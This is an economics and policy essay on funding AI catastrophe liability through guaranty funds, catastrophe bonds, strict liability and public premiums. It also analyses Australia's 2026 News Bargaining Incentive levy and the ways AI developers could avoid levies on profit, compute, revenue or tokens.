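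He modeled the scheme on American state guaranty funds, which charge surviving insurers to pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that as states introduced these funds, insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier investments. They saw no sign that insurers monitoring each other prevented this. The states charged insurers by the size of their business, so charging by risk might have worked better. Customers also had less reason to avoid a risky insurer once its rivals would cover them if it failed, whereas the likely victims of an AI catastrophe never chose the developer.

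To discourage risk-taking, Friedman would make the developer responsible for an accident use up its own money before the others pay anything. He also considers having the others pay sooner, since the failure of a leading developer could interrupt safety work or send its staff and technology to less careful companies. Their payments could then be loans that the developer must repay. The larger danger in the $1 trillion example is that one company's accident would also bankrupt its five most careful competitors. Congress would probably cap the payments to prevent this, as it did for nuclear power, and each developer would then have less reason to monitor the rest.

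For smaller catastrophes, the formula matters more. In a $200 billion accident, the other five developers would have to pay $100 billion, or $20 billion each on average. A developer that cut its share from 20% to 10% would save $10 billion if one of its rivals had such an accident. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, the expected saving is $50 million a year. But Friedman's suggested inputs measure size, so a developer could earn that saving by shrinking but not by testing its models more carefully. To reward care, the formula would need something like the FDIC's examination ratings, and a regulator would need examiners inside the developers to produce them.

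### Bonds that cost unsafe developers more

Catastrophe bonds draw on investors' money instead of an insurer's. Investors put money into a separate fund for a few years, and in return the developer pays them a yearly sum on top of the interest the fund earns. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

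AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them and pay a surcharge that depends on an independent safety score, the Catastrophic Risk Index. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that on top because the risk is so uncertain. The yearly cost is then:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

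If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. In the proposal, this is a starting point for a market that could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

The safety surcharge would be small as well. If a developer had $100 million of cover and a good score cut its rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year. Anthropic earned about that much revenue every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. A developer might fix its paperwork to save $4 million, but it would not postpone a major product. It could also avoid the surcharge by not issuing a bond, unless the government required developers to have cover to get a licence.

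AI Frontiers argues that weak demand from investors might indicate that the danger is greater than developers admit. Investors might also dislike an unfamiliar product, or one that loses money just as their technology shares collapse. Choosing the trigger is also difficult. A court's award of damages is fairly accurate but could take years, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources, is quick to verify but may not match the harm.

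Another proposal, for AI risk bonds, would let each developer define its own trigger. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return from those with poor ratings. If investors care only about their average return, the bond must pay:

R = r / (1 − q)

Here r is the return on a safe investment, including the money invested, and q is the chance that the trigger wipes out the investors' money. If r is 1.04 and q is 4%, the bond must return about 1.083. Cutting q to 2% lowers the required return to about 1.061, which saves the developer about $2.2 million a year on a $100 million bond. Real investors dislike risk and would demand a higher return, especially if the developer disclosed little about its system.

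A developer can reduce q without making its AI any safer, by writing a trigger that almost nothing would set off. A weak trigger protects investors' money, so they should accept a lower return, not demand a higher one as supporters of the idea expect. Victims want the bond to pay out, but they don't take part in the sale. A public body would therefore have to write the trigger, or at least approve it.

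Both kinds of bond also depend on whoever produces the safety score. Developers would have less reason to game a score that changes their costs by a few million dollars a year than one that determines a large tax, but a bond that small would do little for safety. The auditors would need the kind of independence that the Gujarat experiment gave to pollution auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

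### Strict liability without compulsory insurance

A company that won't be held responsible for an accident has little reason to insure against it. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that burden, as it already does for injuries from blasting with dynamite.

The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns against extreme technological risks, would apply this rule to frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations that cause at least one of the following:

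- more than 100 deaths
- more than 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, so a company building on another's model would have a reason to check that model first. Unlike under Friedman's plan, rivals that did not contribute to the model would owe nothing.

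The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability. It would work best for accidents that are large but that the developer could still pay for, such as one that did $20 billion of damage when the developer had $100 billion in assets.

The bill's summary lists no duty to buy insurance, so a developer could comply without any insurer inspecting it or setting a premium. Adding that duty would get developers inspected, but it could give insurers a veto over frontier AI. If the law required $20 billion of cover and no insurer sold that much, it would in effect ban frontier AI. A government might want the power to impose a ban, but it should not leave the decision to insurers who know little about the technology.

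Weil proposes charging developers for losses they couldn't pay by having courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If there are 100 such near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer should pay about $10 billion for each, on top of the actual harm. If there are only ten, each should cost $100 billion, which could again bankrupt the company. The method works only if near misses are common and courts can recognise them. These accidents would also often fall below the Future of Life Institute's thresholds, so the bill would not make it easier for victims to win those cases.

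### When a public body should set the premium

The case for a public premium is strongest for losses larger than a developer and its insurer can pay. In the $1 trillion example, the damage exceeds the developer's assets by $900 billion. If the yearly chance of that loss is 0.1%, the premium for the excess would be $900 million a year, and a developer that halved its risk would save $450 million a year. No private insurer could sell such a policy, because it would need the money to pay the claim. A government can charge the premium without promising to cover the whole loss, because the charge encourages care even if the fund could never compensate everyone. The government would still have to estimate the risk, and an error would distort the premium just as it would a Pigouvian tax.

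A government can also compel a developer to let examiners in, as the FDIC does with banks. Private insurers have to bargain for access, and a developer can switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions. Competition seems to have led cyber insurers to ask fewer questions.

Private premiums make more sense for frequent, moderate losses, such as those caused when an AI customer-service agent makes a mistake or an AI tool misreads mortgage applications. Insurers can learn from many claims, and they lose their own money if they misjudge a customer's risk. Officials have less at stake and may yield to political pressure, as they did in the years when deposit insurance was free. A sensible division would leave the first few hundred million dollars of each loss to private insurers and apply a public premium to the rest.

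Allen proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the one Congress created for terrorism in 2002, and writes that it would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. The terrorism scheme charges insurers nothing in advance. A free backstop for AI would relieve insurers of the worst losses without giving developers any reason to prevent them. Britain's terrorism pool collects annual premiums from its members and pays the government for its guarantee. An AI backstop could likewise charge premiums, with lower rates for developers that examiners found to be safer.

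A public premium is just a tax if a company can't lower it by becoming safer. Flat-rate deposit insurance was one example, and the shared nuclear payment is another, though operators would owe it only after an accident. Friedman's formula would have the same flaw if it counted only computing power, parameters and revenue. Money from such charges can still compensate victims, and a high enough charge can shrink an industry, but a developer that spent $100 million on safety would owe as much as before.

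## Australia's levy on platforms without news deals

In August 2026 Australia passed a conditional levy that will apply to several developers of advanced AI, including Google and Meta. The News Bargaining Incentive charges large social media and search companies 2.75% of their Australian advertising revenue, but cancels the charge if they pay Australian news publishers enough. Its passage shows that a government can write such a levy for technology multinationals and win support from both main parties. It is too early to tell whether the companies will sign deals with publishers or pay the levy.

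### The loophole in the 2021 code

Australia first tried to make platforms pay for news with the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021. The treasurer could designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. The Hindu reported that Facebook and Google signed deals with publishers before parliament passed the code, to avoid these rules. Opposition senator Henderson cites reports that publishers received about A$250 million under the code (*Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*).

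But a platform could avoid the code by removing news. Meta, which owns Facebook, had already blocked news in Canada after a similar law took effect in 2023, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. In 2024 it withdrew from its Australian deals.

Suppose news deals cost a platform A$20 million a year and carrying news earns it an extra A$5 million. The platform would have been A$15 million better off dropping news under the code. Dropping news doesn't reduce the new levy, so the platform has to choose between making deals and paying the charge. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) describes the levy as a price on refusing to negotiate.

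### Who owes the charge

The enacted law sets a rate of 2.75% and a minimum of eight deals, according to *Australia* (2026), KPMG's summary of the law. News reports disagree about these terms because the government was still changing them in the week of the vote. The rate was 2.5% until the government raised it on 20 August, the day the bill passed. The minimum number of deals rose from four in the draft to six, and then to eight.

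A corporate group owes the charge if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users, or a search service with more than 10 million, and earns more than A$250 million (about US$178 million) a year from digital advertising on those services in Australia. The government expects this to cover Google, Meta and TikTok, and eventually Microsoft's LinkedIn, though in August it was unsure whether LinkedIn had reached the revenue threshold. Once a group crosses that threshold, it owes 2.75% of all its covered revenue, so its charge jumps from nothing to almost A$7 million. LinkedIn may therefore have a reason to keep its Australian advertising revenue slightly below the threshold.

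The rate applies to revenue from two years earlier, so the 2026–27 charge depends on 2024–25 revenue. Each dollar the platform pays to a small or medium publisher (roughly, one with turnover below A$50 million) cancels A$2 of the charge, and each dollar paid to a larger publisher cancels A$1.50. To get any reduction, the platform must have new spending with at least eight separate news groups. Deals with any one group can cancel at most a quarter of the charge.

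### The bill on A$1 billion of revenue

A platform with A$1 billion of covered revenue in the relevant year starts with a charge of A$27.5 million. If it signs no deals, it pays the full charge to the tax office. To cancel the charge, it needs deals worth A$18.3 million with large publishers, A$13.75 million with small ones, or an amount in between with a mixture of both.

Company tax widens the difference. The Australian Taxation Office's page *News bargaining incentive* explains that companies can't deduct the charge from their taxable profit, while AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) describes the deals as tax-deductible. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, a platform with enough taxable profit there saves 30 cents in tax for every dollar it pays publishers.

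| | No deals | Large publishers only | Small publishers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to publishers | Nothing | A$18.3 million | A$13.75 million |
| Charge paid | A$27.5 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cost after company tax | A$27.5 million | A$12.8 million | A$9.6 million |

Because the minimum is eight deals, a platform that paid A$18.3 million to seven publishers would still owe the full A$27.5 million, and it couldn't carry the spending forward to a later year. But the eighth deal may not have to be large. Each news group can cancel up to about A$6.9 million of this charge, so four groups could cancel all of it. KPMG mentions no minimum size for a deal, so a platform might pay four publishers well and give the other four token sums, which limits how much the eight-deal minimum protects small publishers.

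### How the terms changed

The government published a draft in April 2026 and changed it three times in August.

| Version | Rate | Revenue charged | Minimum deals | Most one news group can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April draft | 2.25% | All Australian revenue | 4 | 25% |
| 3 August revision | 2.5% | Australian digital advertising | 6 | About 17% |
| 13 August bill | 2.5% | Australian digital advertising | 8 | 25% |
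| Final law | 2.75% | Australian digital advertising | 8 | 25% |

Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, defended the narrower base in the Australian Government's *Press conference Canberra*. He argued that a charge on all revenue would have discouraged technology companies from expanding their other business in Australia, and that the higher rate would keep the total raised the same. The change lowered the bill for some companies and raised it for others. A platform with A$1 billion from advertising and A$1 billion from other sales would owe A$27.5 million under the final law, down from A$45 million under the draft. A platform with only the A$1 billion from advertising would also owe A$27.5 million, up from A$22.5 million.

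Publishers objected to the August revision. Michael Miller, who runs News Corp's Australian business, told AdNews that the changes would "gut the incentive" to make fair deals. News Corp and Nine, another large publisher, also opposed the 17% cap because they thought it undervalued the companies that employ the most journalists. According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), the government restored the 25% cap but raised the minimum number of deals to eight, which smaller publishers wanted. It also based the levy on revenue from two years earlier instead of three, which increases the bill for any platform whose revenue is growing.

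The opposition then secured the rise to 2.75%, by Henderson's account. For the A$1 billion platform, this raised the charge by A$2.5 million, but it also raised the cost of the large-publisher deals needed to cancel the charge by about A$1.7 million. The saving from making deals therefore grew by only about A$800,000 before tax. Raising the rate of an AI safety levy, by contrast, wouldn't make a safety test more expensive to pass.

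### American objections

Meta argued in June that the draft broke the trade agreement between the United States and Australia (Constantin, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, 2026). The company also says that publishers post their stories on its platforms voluntarily because doing so brings them readers and advertising revenue (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026).

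CCIA, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sets out the legal argument in more detail in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). It cites a clause that forbids either country from making an advantage, such as avoiding a tax, conditional on meeting domestic-content requirements. It also contends that the law treats American companies worse than similar Australian ones, and that the levy has little to do with news because it charges a platform that carries none.

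The White House attacked the draft in the spring. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, said President Trump would defend American technology companies from "digital services taxes and other forms of foreign extortion" (Gray, 2026, *Australia waits on retaliation from the US over the News Bargaining Incentive*). Digital services taxes are charges on the revenue that technology companies earn from a country's users. Gao thinks the Australian levy looks remarkably like one (2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

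Mulino replied that the law was consistent with all of Australia's obligations. After it passed, he said it "would stack up" against an investigation under Section 301, the American procedure for retaliating against unfair trade practices. His reasons were that the levy applies to platforms from any country and aims to encourage deals, not to raise government revenue (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*).

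This answers the complaint about discrimination better than the one about domestic content. TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, faces the same rules as Meta, but every platform has to pay Australian publishers to get the discount. An AI safety levy could avoid the domestic content complaint if it accepted tests by qualified examiners from any country. The discrimination complaint would probably remain, since many of the developers that a foreign government would want to charge are American.

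### The first bills

By early December 2026, no platform appeared to have announced a deal under the new law or a payment of the charge. The United States did not appear to have opened a formal trade case over the law, although industry groups such as NetChoice had called for a Section 301 investigation in August.

The timetable partly explains the silence. Under the rules KPMG describes, returns for the first year, 2025–26, are due by the end of December 2026, and platforms must pay within 21 days of their assessment. Google and Meta report by calendar year, so their first charge seems to cover 2025, which ended almost eight months before the law passed. According to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, a deal counts only if the platform finalises it before its reporting period ends. Transitional rules accept a wider range of deals at first,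 but a platform that had none in 2025 may be unable to reduce its first bill. Google and Meta have until 31 December to sign deals that count for 2026.

The government announced the plan in December 2024, so platforms had warning. The threat of the 2021 code had been enough to produce deals, but in August 2026 Mulino said that this time a number of platforms were waiting to see the final law. They had good reason to wait while the terms were still changing, so the delay doesn't show that they will refuse to make deals.

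Using the 2.5% rate, Mulino estimated that fair deals would bring publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year, and that the charge would raise A$350 million to A$400 million if platforms made no deals. At 2.75%, the charge would raise A$385 million to A$440 million. These are forecasts, and even a large payment to publishers in 2027 would need to be compared with what platforms would have paid without the levy. Before the new law, for instance, Nine signed an agreement letting Microsoft's Copilot use its journalism, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Microsoft strikes Australian-first AI news deal with Nine*. If such agreements count towards the discount, platforms will receive part of it for spending that the levy didn't cause.

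### What an AI levy could copy

The most useful feature for an AI levy is that a platform owes the charge unless it proves it has earned a reduction. If a law taxed developers only for failing a safety test, a developer could avoid the tax by refusing to take the test, a gap like the one in the 2021 code. The Australian law also makes all companies in a group liable for the bill and lets the tax office disregard schemes whose main purpose or effect is to reduce it. An AI levy would need both rules, because a developer could otherwise split its business into smaller companies.

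The condition is much harder to copy for AI. A tax officer can read a contract with a publisher and check that the money arrived, but a developer can't produce a similar document to prove that a model is safe. Even with news deals, a platform could present some of its ordinary advertising budget as support for journalism. The rules limit this during the transition by letting advertising and marketing payments to a publisher count for at most 40% of the value of each deal.

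Australia could also guarantee that meeting the condition would cost less than the charge, because it decided how much eligible spending would reduce the charge. Each dollar spent takes at least A$1.50 off, up to the cap. No government can set the cost of making an AI model safe, so some developers might find it cheaper to pay the levy.

In Australia, a platform that pays the levy instead of making news deals would still serve much of the law's purpose, because the government will distribute the money to news businesses. It will allocate most of the money by the number of journalists each publisher employs, with extra weight for small and regional publishers, and up to 10% will go to grants, according to a summary by the law firm JWS, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). But if an AI developer pays instead of making its model safer, the model remains dangerous. The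 money could fund safety research, but that might not help with a model already on sale.

Publishers may also have a reason to refuse deals, because they receive the money from the charge. By Mulino's figures, they would collectively receive more if the platforms paid the charge than if they made deals. Researchers at UTS (2026), a Sydney university, criticised a mechanism that would also give large publishers with deals high priority for money from the charge. An AI levy that funded its own examiners would create the same conflict of interest.

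Some publishers doubt that the discount will persuade platforms to sign deals. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the publisher Man of Many, wrote that no platform would trade "a global precedent for a discount here, at any offset rate", according to PIJI, a journalism research group. If signing in Australia encouraged ten other countries to demand similar payments, a platform might prefer to pay the Australian charge. This problem should be smaller for a levy on AI developers, because a developer could use much of the same safety work in every country, whereas a platform has to pay publishers separately in each one.

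The law doesn't cover stand-alone AI services that answer questions without searching the internet, but it does cover search engines that use AI to summarise their results. Mulino said the government had kept AI separate because it was considering payment for creative work through a separate process that includes copyright. The exclusion could shrink the levy's base if people started asking chatbots questions they once typed into a search engine, because advertising revenue would move with them.

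The two-year delay in measuring revenue would also make the levy too small for fast-growing AI developers. The delay matters little for a mature advertising business, and it lets the company know its charge in advance. But a developer whose revenue tripled every year would owe the levy on only a ninth of its current revenue, so a nominal rate of 2.75% would amount to about 0.3% of current revenue.

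## How multinationals escape levies and how governments retaliate

A multinational can escape a levy on profit more easily than any other kind. A levy on sales to local customers is much harder to avoid, but it is also the kind that the United States has threatened to punish with tariffs. Each tax base has its own gaps:

| Tax base | How a developer could escape | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
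| Profit | Book it in a low-tax country, or have none | A minimum tax, though only if there is a profit |
| Compute | Train abroad, or leave work out of the count | Charging for worldwide compute, with itemised records |
| Revenue | Hide AI sales in a bundle, or sell through another company | A fixed rule for splitting prices, and one bill for the whole group |
| Tokens | Serve them from abroad, or under-report them | Charging by the customer's location, with audits |

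### Profit that moves or does not exist

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion of profit from German customers, and its German subsidiary pays $950 million in licence fees to a sister company in a country without a profit tax. Germany can then tax only the remaining $50 million. This practice is called profit shifting. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but unrelated companies rarely trade the rights to a frontier model, so there is no market price for comparison. When Facebook moved rights to its technology to Ireland in 2010, it valued them at $6.3 billion. The US tax authority argued for about $20 billion, and in 2025 a court valued them at roughly $7.8 billion.

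Economists have to infer how much profit companies shift. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman compared companies' profits with the wages they paid. Foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for each dollar of wages, while local companies reported less than $1. The researchers treated such excess profits in tax havens as earned elsewhere, and estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries, or more than $600 billion. Wier and Zucman later put the share at 37% for 2019, or almost $1 trillion, up from less than 2% in the 1970s.

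Javier Garcia-Bernardo and Petr Janský instead used the reports that large multinationals file on their profits, staff and taxes in each country. They estimated that companies shifted more than $850 billion of profit in 2017. It is reassuring that the two methods give similar totals, but the totals depend heavily on accounting definitions. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson found that some American data include the same profit twice, once for the subsidiary that earned it and again for the company that owns the subsidiary. Correcting this cut one estimate of the US government's losses from 30–45% of corporate tax revenue to 4–8%.

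A small levy on profit would probably still collect most of what an ordinary company owed. In a review of the research, Sebastian Beer, Ruud de Mooij and Li Liu found that raising a country's tax rate by one percentage point reduces the profit reported there by about 1% on average. Frontier developers could well respond more strongly, because they can assign their most valuable asset, their model weights, to any subsidiary.

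Frontier AI developers may also have no profit to shift. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. A 2% levy on operating profit would have raised nothing in that quarter and given the company no immediate reason to meet a safety condition. A 2% levy on revenue would have come to about $340 million.

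### How the global minimum tax would treat a levy

The global minimum tax is an international agreement to tax large multinationals at 15% or more of their profit in every country where they operate. More than 65 countries have begun to implement it, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). It applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide, *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026). If a group books €1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, the shortfall is 10%, or €100 million, before an allowance for staff and equipment. That country has the first chance to collect the shortfall. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

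American groups became exempt from much of the global minimum tax in 2026. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries whose taxes it thought unfair. It dropped the plan after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the top-up taxes that other countries collect on profit booked outside their borders. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) describes the resulting agreement among 147 countries and jurisdictions. Profit that an American developer books in Ireland still faces Ireland's own 15% minimum. If the developer books the profit in a country with no such minimum, only the United States can tax it further, under its own rules for foreign profits.

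The 15% test counts taxes on profit. A levy on revenue, compute or tokens would normally count as a business cost, so paying it would not help a developer reach 15%, and a waiver would not push the developer below that rate.

The 15% minimum tax could cancel the benefit of waiving a levy on profit. Suppose a country taxes profit at 10% and adds a 5% levy that it waives for developers that pass a safety test. A developer with €1 billion of profit there would save €50 million by passing. But its tax rate would then be 10%, so it would owe the €50 million in minimum tax instead. In a country with a 25% profit tax, the developer could keep the whole saving. An American developer could also keep it in the first country if that country had no minimum tax of its own.

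Tax credits for safety research face a similar problem. Suppose a developer owes 15% on €1 billion of profit and receives a €50 million credit. If the credit reduces its tax bill, the developer's rate falls to 10% and the minimum tax cancels the benefit. If the government instead pays the credit in cash within four years, it counts as income, and the minimum tax takes back only about €7.5 million.

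The 2026 agreement also protects some credits that reward spending or production. Mayer Brown explains that a group can count these as tax paid, up to a cap that depends on its payroll and physical assets. One version of the cap is 1% of the value of those assets, so a developer with €20 billion of data centres in a country could protect €200 million of credits. A credit for safety spending might qualify if it were open to companies generally, but a waiver for passing a test probably would not, because it rewards a result rather than spending or production.

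### Moving compute or counting less of it

A levy on computing power used within a country gives developers a reason to train elsewhere. Training is easier to move than running models for customers, because no user is waiting for an answer. If a training run needs $1 billion of computing power and the levy is 5%, the developer avoids $50 million in levy by moving the run abroad, and will do so if the move adds less than that to its costs. Developers would probably move slowly, because data centres take years to build and American export controls limit where the best chips can go.

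A developer's home country could close this gap by charging for all the computing power the group uses worldwide, but the developer might then move its headquarters. Irwin and colleagues take that risk seriously and cite research on taxes and innovation. However, one of the main studies they cite, by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, looked at individuals rather than companies. It found that top inventors living abroad responded strongly to income tax rates, while those in their home country hardly responded. This is weak evidence that a levy of a few per cent would drive out a whole company.

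A developer can also lower its levy without relocating by counting less of its spending or computation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. Suppose a developer makes ten trial runs of 10²⁵ operations each before a final run of 10²⁶. If the levy is proportional to compute, counting only the final run would halve it.

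Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including failed runs, data preparation and the training of "teacher" models like R1. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches of work. They would also set separate thresholds for money and computing power. A developer can save computing power by paying people to write training data, or save money by having a model generate it, so a threshold on only one would be easier to game.

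Two of the exemptions that Casper and colleagues propose need limits. The first covers models and data that anyone can download free, because the cost of making them may be unknown. A developer could exploit it by publishing a half-trained model and then counting only the cost of the remaining training. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released within about the previous six months, and treating formal partners as one developer. A company could still get the exemption by waiting seven months, but its rivals would have the half-trained model during that time.

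The second exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing whether a model could help with an attack. Without it, a compute levy would make safety tests more expensive. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. But like the Chinese companies that inflated their research spending, the developer would have an incentive to relabel ordinary work as exempt.

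### Bundled sales and divided companies

Revenue is easy to audit as a total but hard to divide between AI and everything else. In 2024 Google sold a standard business package of email and office software for $12 a month per user and charged another $20 for its Gemini AI tools. In January 2025 it put the AI tools into the package and raised the price to $14. The monthly AI revenue from each user could now be $2 (the price increase) or $14 (the whole package). Accountants would usually divide the price in proportion to what each part costs alone. At the old prices, that makes the AI share 20/32 of $14, or $8.75.

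A law could impose that method, but the separate prices go out of date once a company stops selling the parts separately. The law could instead apply the levy to all of a developer's revenue. At 2%, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would owe about $8 billion on its 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion, most of which came from advertising. Developers could no longer avoid the levy by hiding AI revenue in a bundle, but Alphabet would pay several times as much as Anthropic for failing the same test.

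The law also has to say which company in a group owes the money. Suppose one subsidiary trains the model, a second owns it and a third sells it for $68 billion a year. The owner pays the training company its costs of $10 billion plus 5%. A 2% levy would raise $210 million if charged only on the training company's revenue, but $1.36 billion if charged on the group's sales to outsiders. The group's consolidated accounts, which cancel out payments between its own companies, are therefore a better starting point. All the group's companies should be liable for the bill, as under Australia's platform levy.

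Consolidated accounts don't cover independent resellers, such as Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud service. The simplest rule would be to charge the levy once, on the final sale, whoever makes it, and let the seller recover the money from the developer under their contract.

### Charging where the customer is

A country can avoid many of these problems by basing the levy on a developer's sales to local customers, because the amount owed then doesn't depend on where the developer books its profit or keeps its computers. If a customer in Greece spends $1,000 on tokens, a 2% Greek levy is $20, even if a data centre in Norway produces the tokens for a company in California. Irwin and colleagues favour this approach partly because it would give poorer countries a share of the revenue even though they have no frontier developers.

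Governments already tax foreign sellers based on where their customers are. Under the European Union's value added tax, a company that sells digital services to consumers normally needs two pieces of evidence of where a customer lives, such as a billing address and an IP address. Britain's digital services tax, a 2% charge on large platforms' revenue from British users, can raise money from companies that book profits elsewhere. The National Audit Office found that it raised £358 million in its first year, 30% more than forecast.

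Business customers are harder to locate. A carmaker with offices in ten countries could buy all its AI through a subsidiary in the one country without a levy, so the other countries would have to base their levies on where employees use the service. Irwin and colleagues would avoid this problem by taxing only final consumption and exempting sales between businesses. That makes sense for a tax meant to raise revenue without distorting production, but a safety levy with the same exemption would miss much of what frontier developers sell.

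A foreign developer with no local staff or bank account could also refuse to pay. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A tax authority could use similar pressure, for example by telling app stores and card companies not to handle an unregistered developer's sales. This would work better against paid services than free ones.

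### Auditing tokens

A levy charged per token needs a reliable count, which only the developer can easily produce. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the developer's model check it in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. They borrow the idea from Norway, where the state sets a standard price for taxing oil so that companies can't understate what they sold it for.
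3. If that fails too, the developer has to show outside auditors how the model generates its output.

The first two stages don't work yet. A program can split the same word into one token or two, so a developer could bill the customer for two and report one. It could also run a cheaper model than the one it claims to run, or fail to report the hidden text that many models generate before they answer. An average is a poor substitute for a count when one request needs 500 tokens and another 500,000. Irwin and colleagues accept that for now an audit would need the third stage, which developers would resist because it exposes trade secrets. They suggest research on hidden patterns in a model's output that identify the model, and on secure chips that record what they run.

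The cloud company may not be independent either. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that is both developer and cloud provider, but that company would then be checking itself.

Most of the problem of counting tokens disappears if the levy is a percentage of the customer's bill, as in their example of a 10% tax. The tax office can compare the developer's accounts with its customers' invoices, neither of which has to record token counts. The audit methods may be more useful for checking the condition for the waiver, since they could reveal whether a developer was serving the model it had certified.

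### Models that stay inside the company

A levy on sales misses any model that a developer keeps for its own use, but the law could close that gap in more than one way.

A government could tax a developer's internal use of its models as if it were a sale. If the developer's own staff and software used tokens that customers would have bought for $5 billion, a 2% levy would be $100 million. But an unreleased model has no market price, and the developer would choose a low one. Computing power would be a better measure, since an internal model uses chips just as a public one does.

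A simpler remedy is to make the condition broader than the tax base. The law could tax a developer's revenue from public models but waive the tax only if all its powerful models, including internal ones, met the standard. A developer with $68 billion in sales would risk a $1.36 billion tax bill by keeping one untested model in its research department. Examiners would need access to the company, which a government would find hard to get if the developer had only customers in its country.

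### Switching to models that nobody charges for

Customers can also escape a levy by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without paying the developer. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

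These companies switched without any levy, so the report doesn't show how many more would switch because of one. A small levy would probably cause few more to switch. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open one costs $2 to run. A 2% levy raises the closed model's price to $10.20. A customer that has turned down a saving of $8 is unlikely to switch for another 20 cents. A 30% levy would have more effect, as would a condition that kept the best closed models off the market for months.

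A government could charge cloud companies that sell access to uncertified open-weight models, whoever made them. A company that runs such a model on its own chips would still escape the charge. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these companies, but it would be an expensive way to collect a small levy. The House chairs would instead bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would prevent leakage in those uses whatever the rate of the levy, but it wouldn't stop an ordinary business from choosing a Chinese model for its website.

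### What happened to digital services taxes

The US government's response to digital services taxes is the best guide to how it would respond to a foreign levy on American AI developers. Its threats have stopped some of these taxes.

Canada's 3% tax applied to revenue back to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada withdrew it two days later, and the talks resumed. The parliamentary budget office had estimated that the tax would raise about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sold about C$600 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra American tariff averaging only 0.25% would have cost as much as the tax raised. The concession earned little lasting goodwill, since Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods in August and ended the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

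India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, and New Zealand dropped a planned tax the following month. But several European taxes have survived. *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (Wham, 2026), a statement from the technology industry's lobby, estimates that five countries collected about $3.6 billion from these taxes in 2025, 20% more than in 2024.

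| Place | Rate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% | Withdrawn the day before the first payment |
| India | 6% | Abolished in April 2025 |
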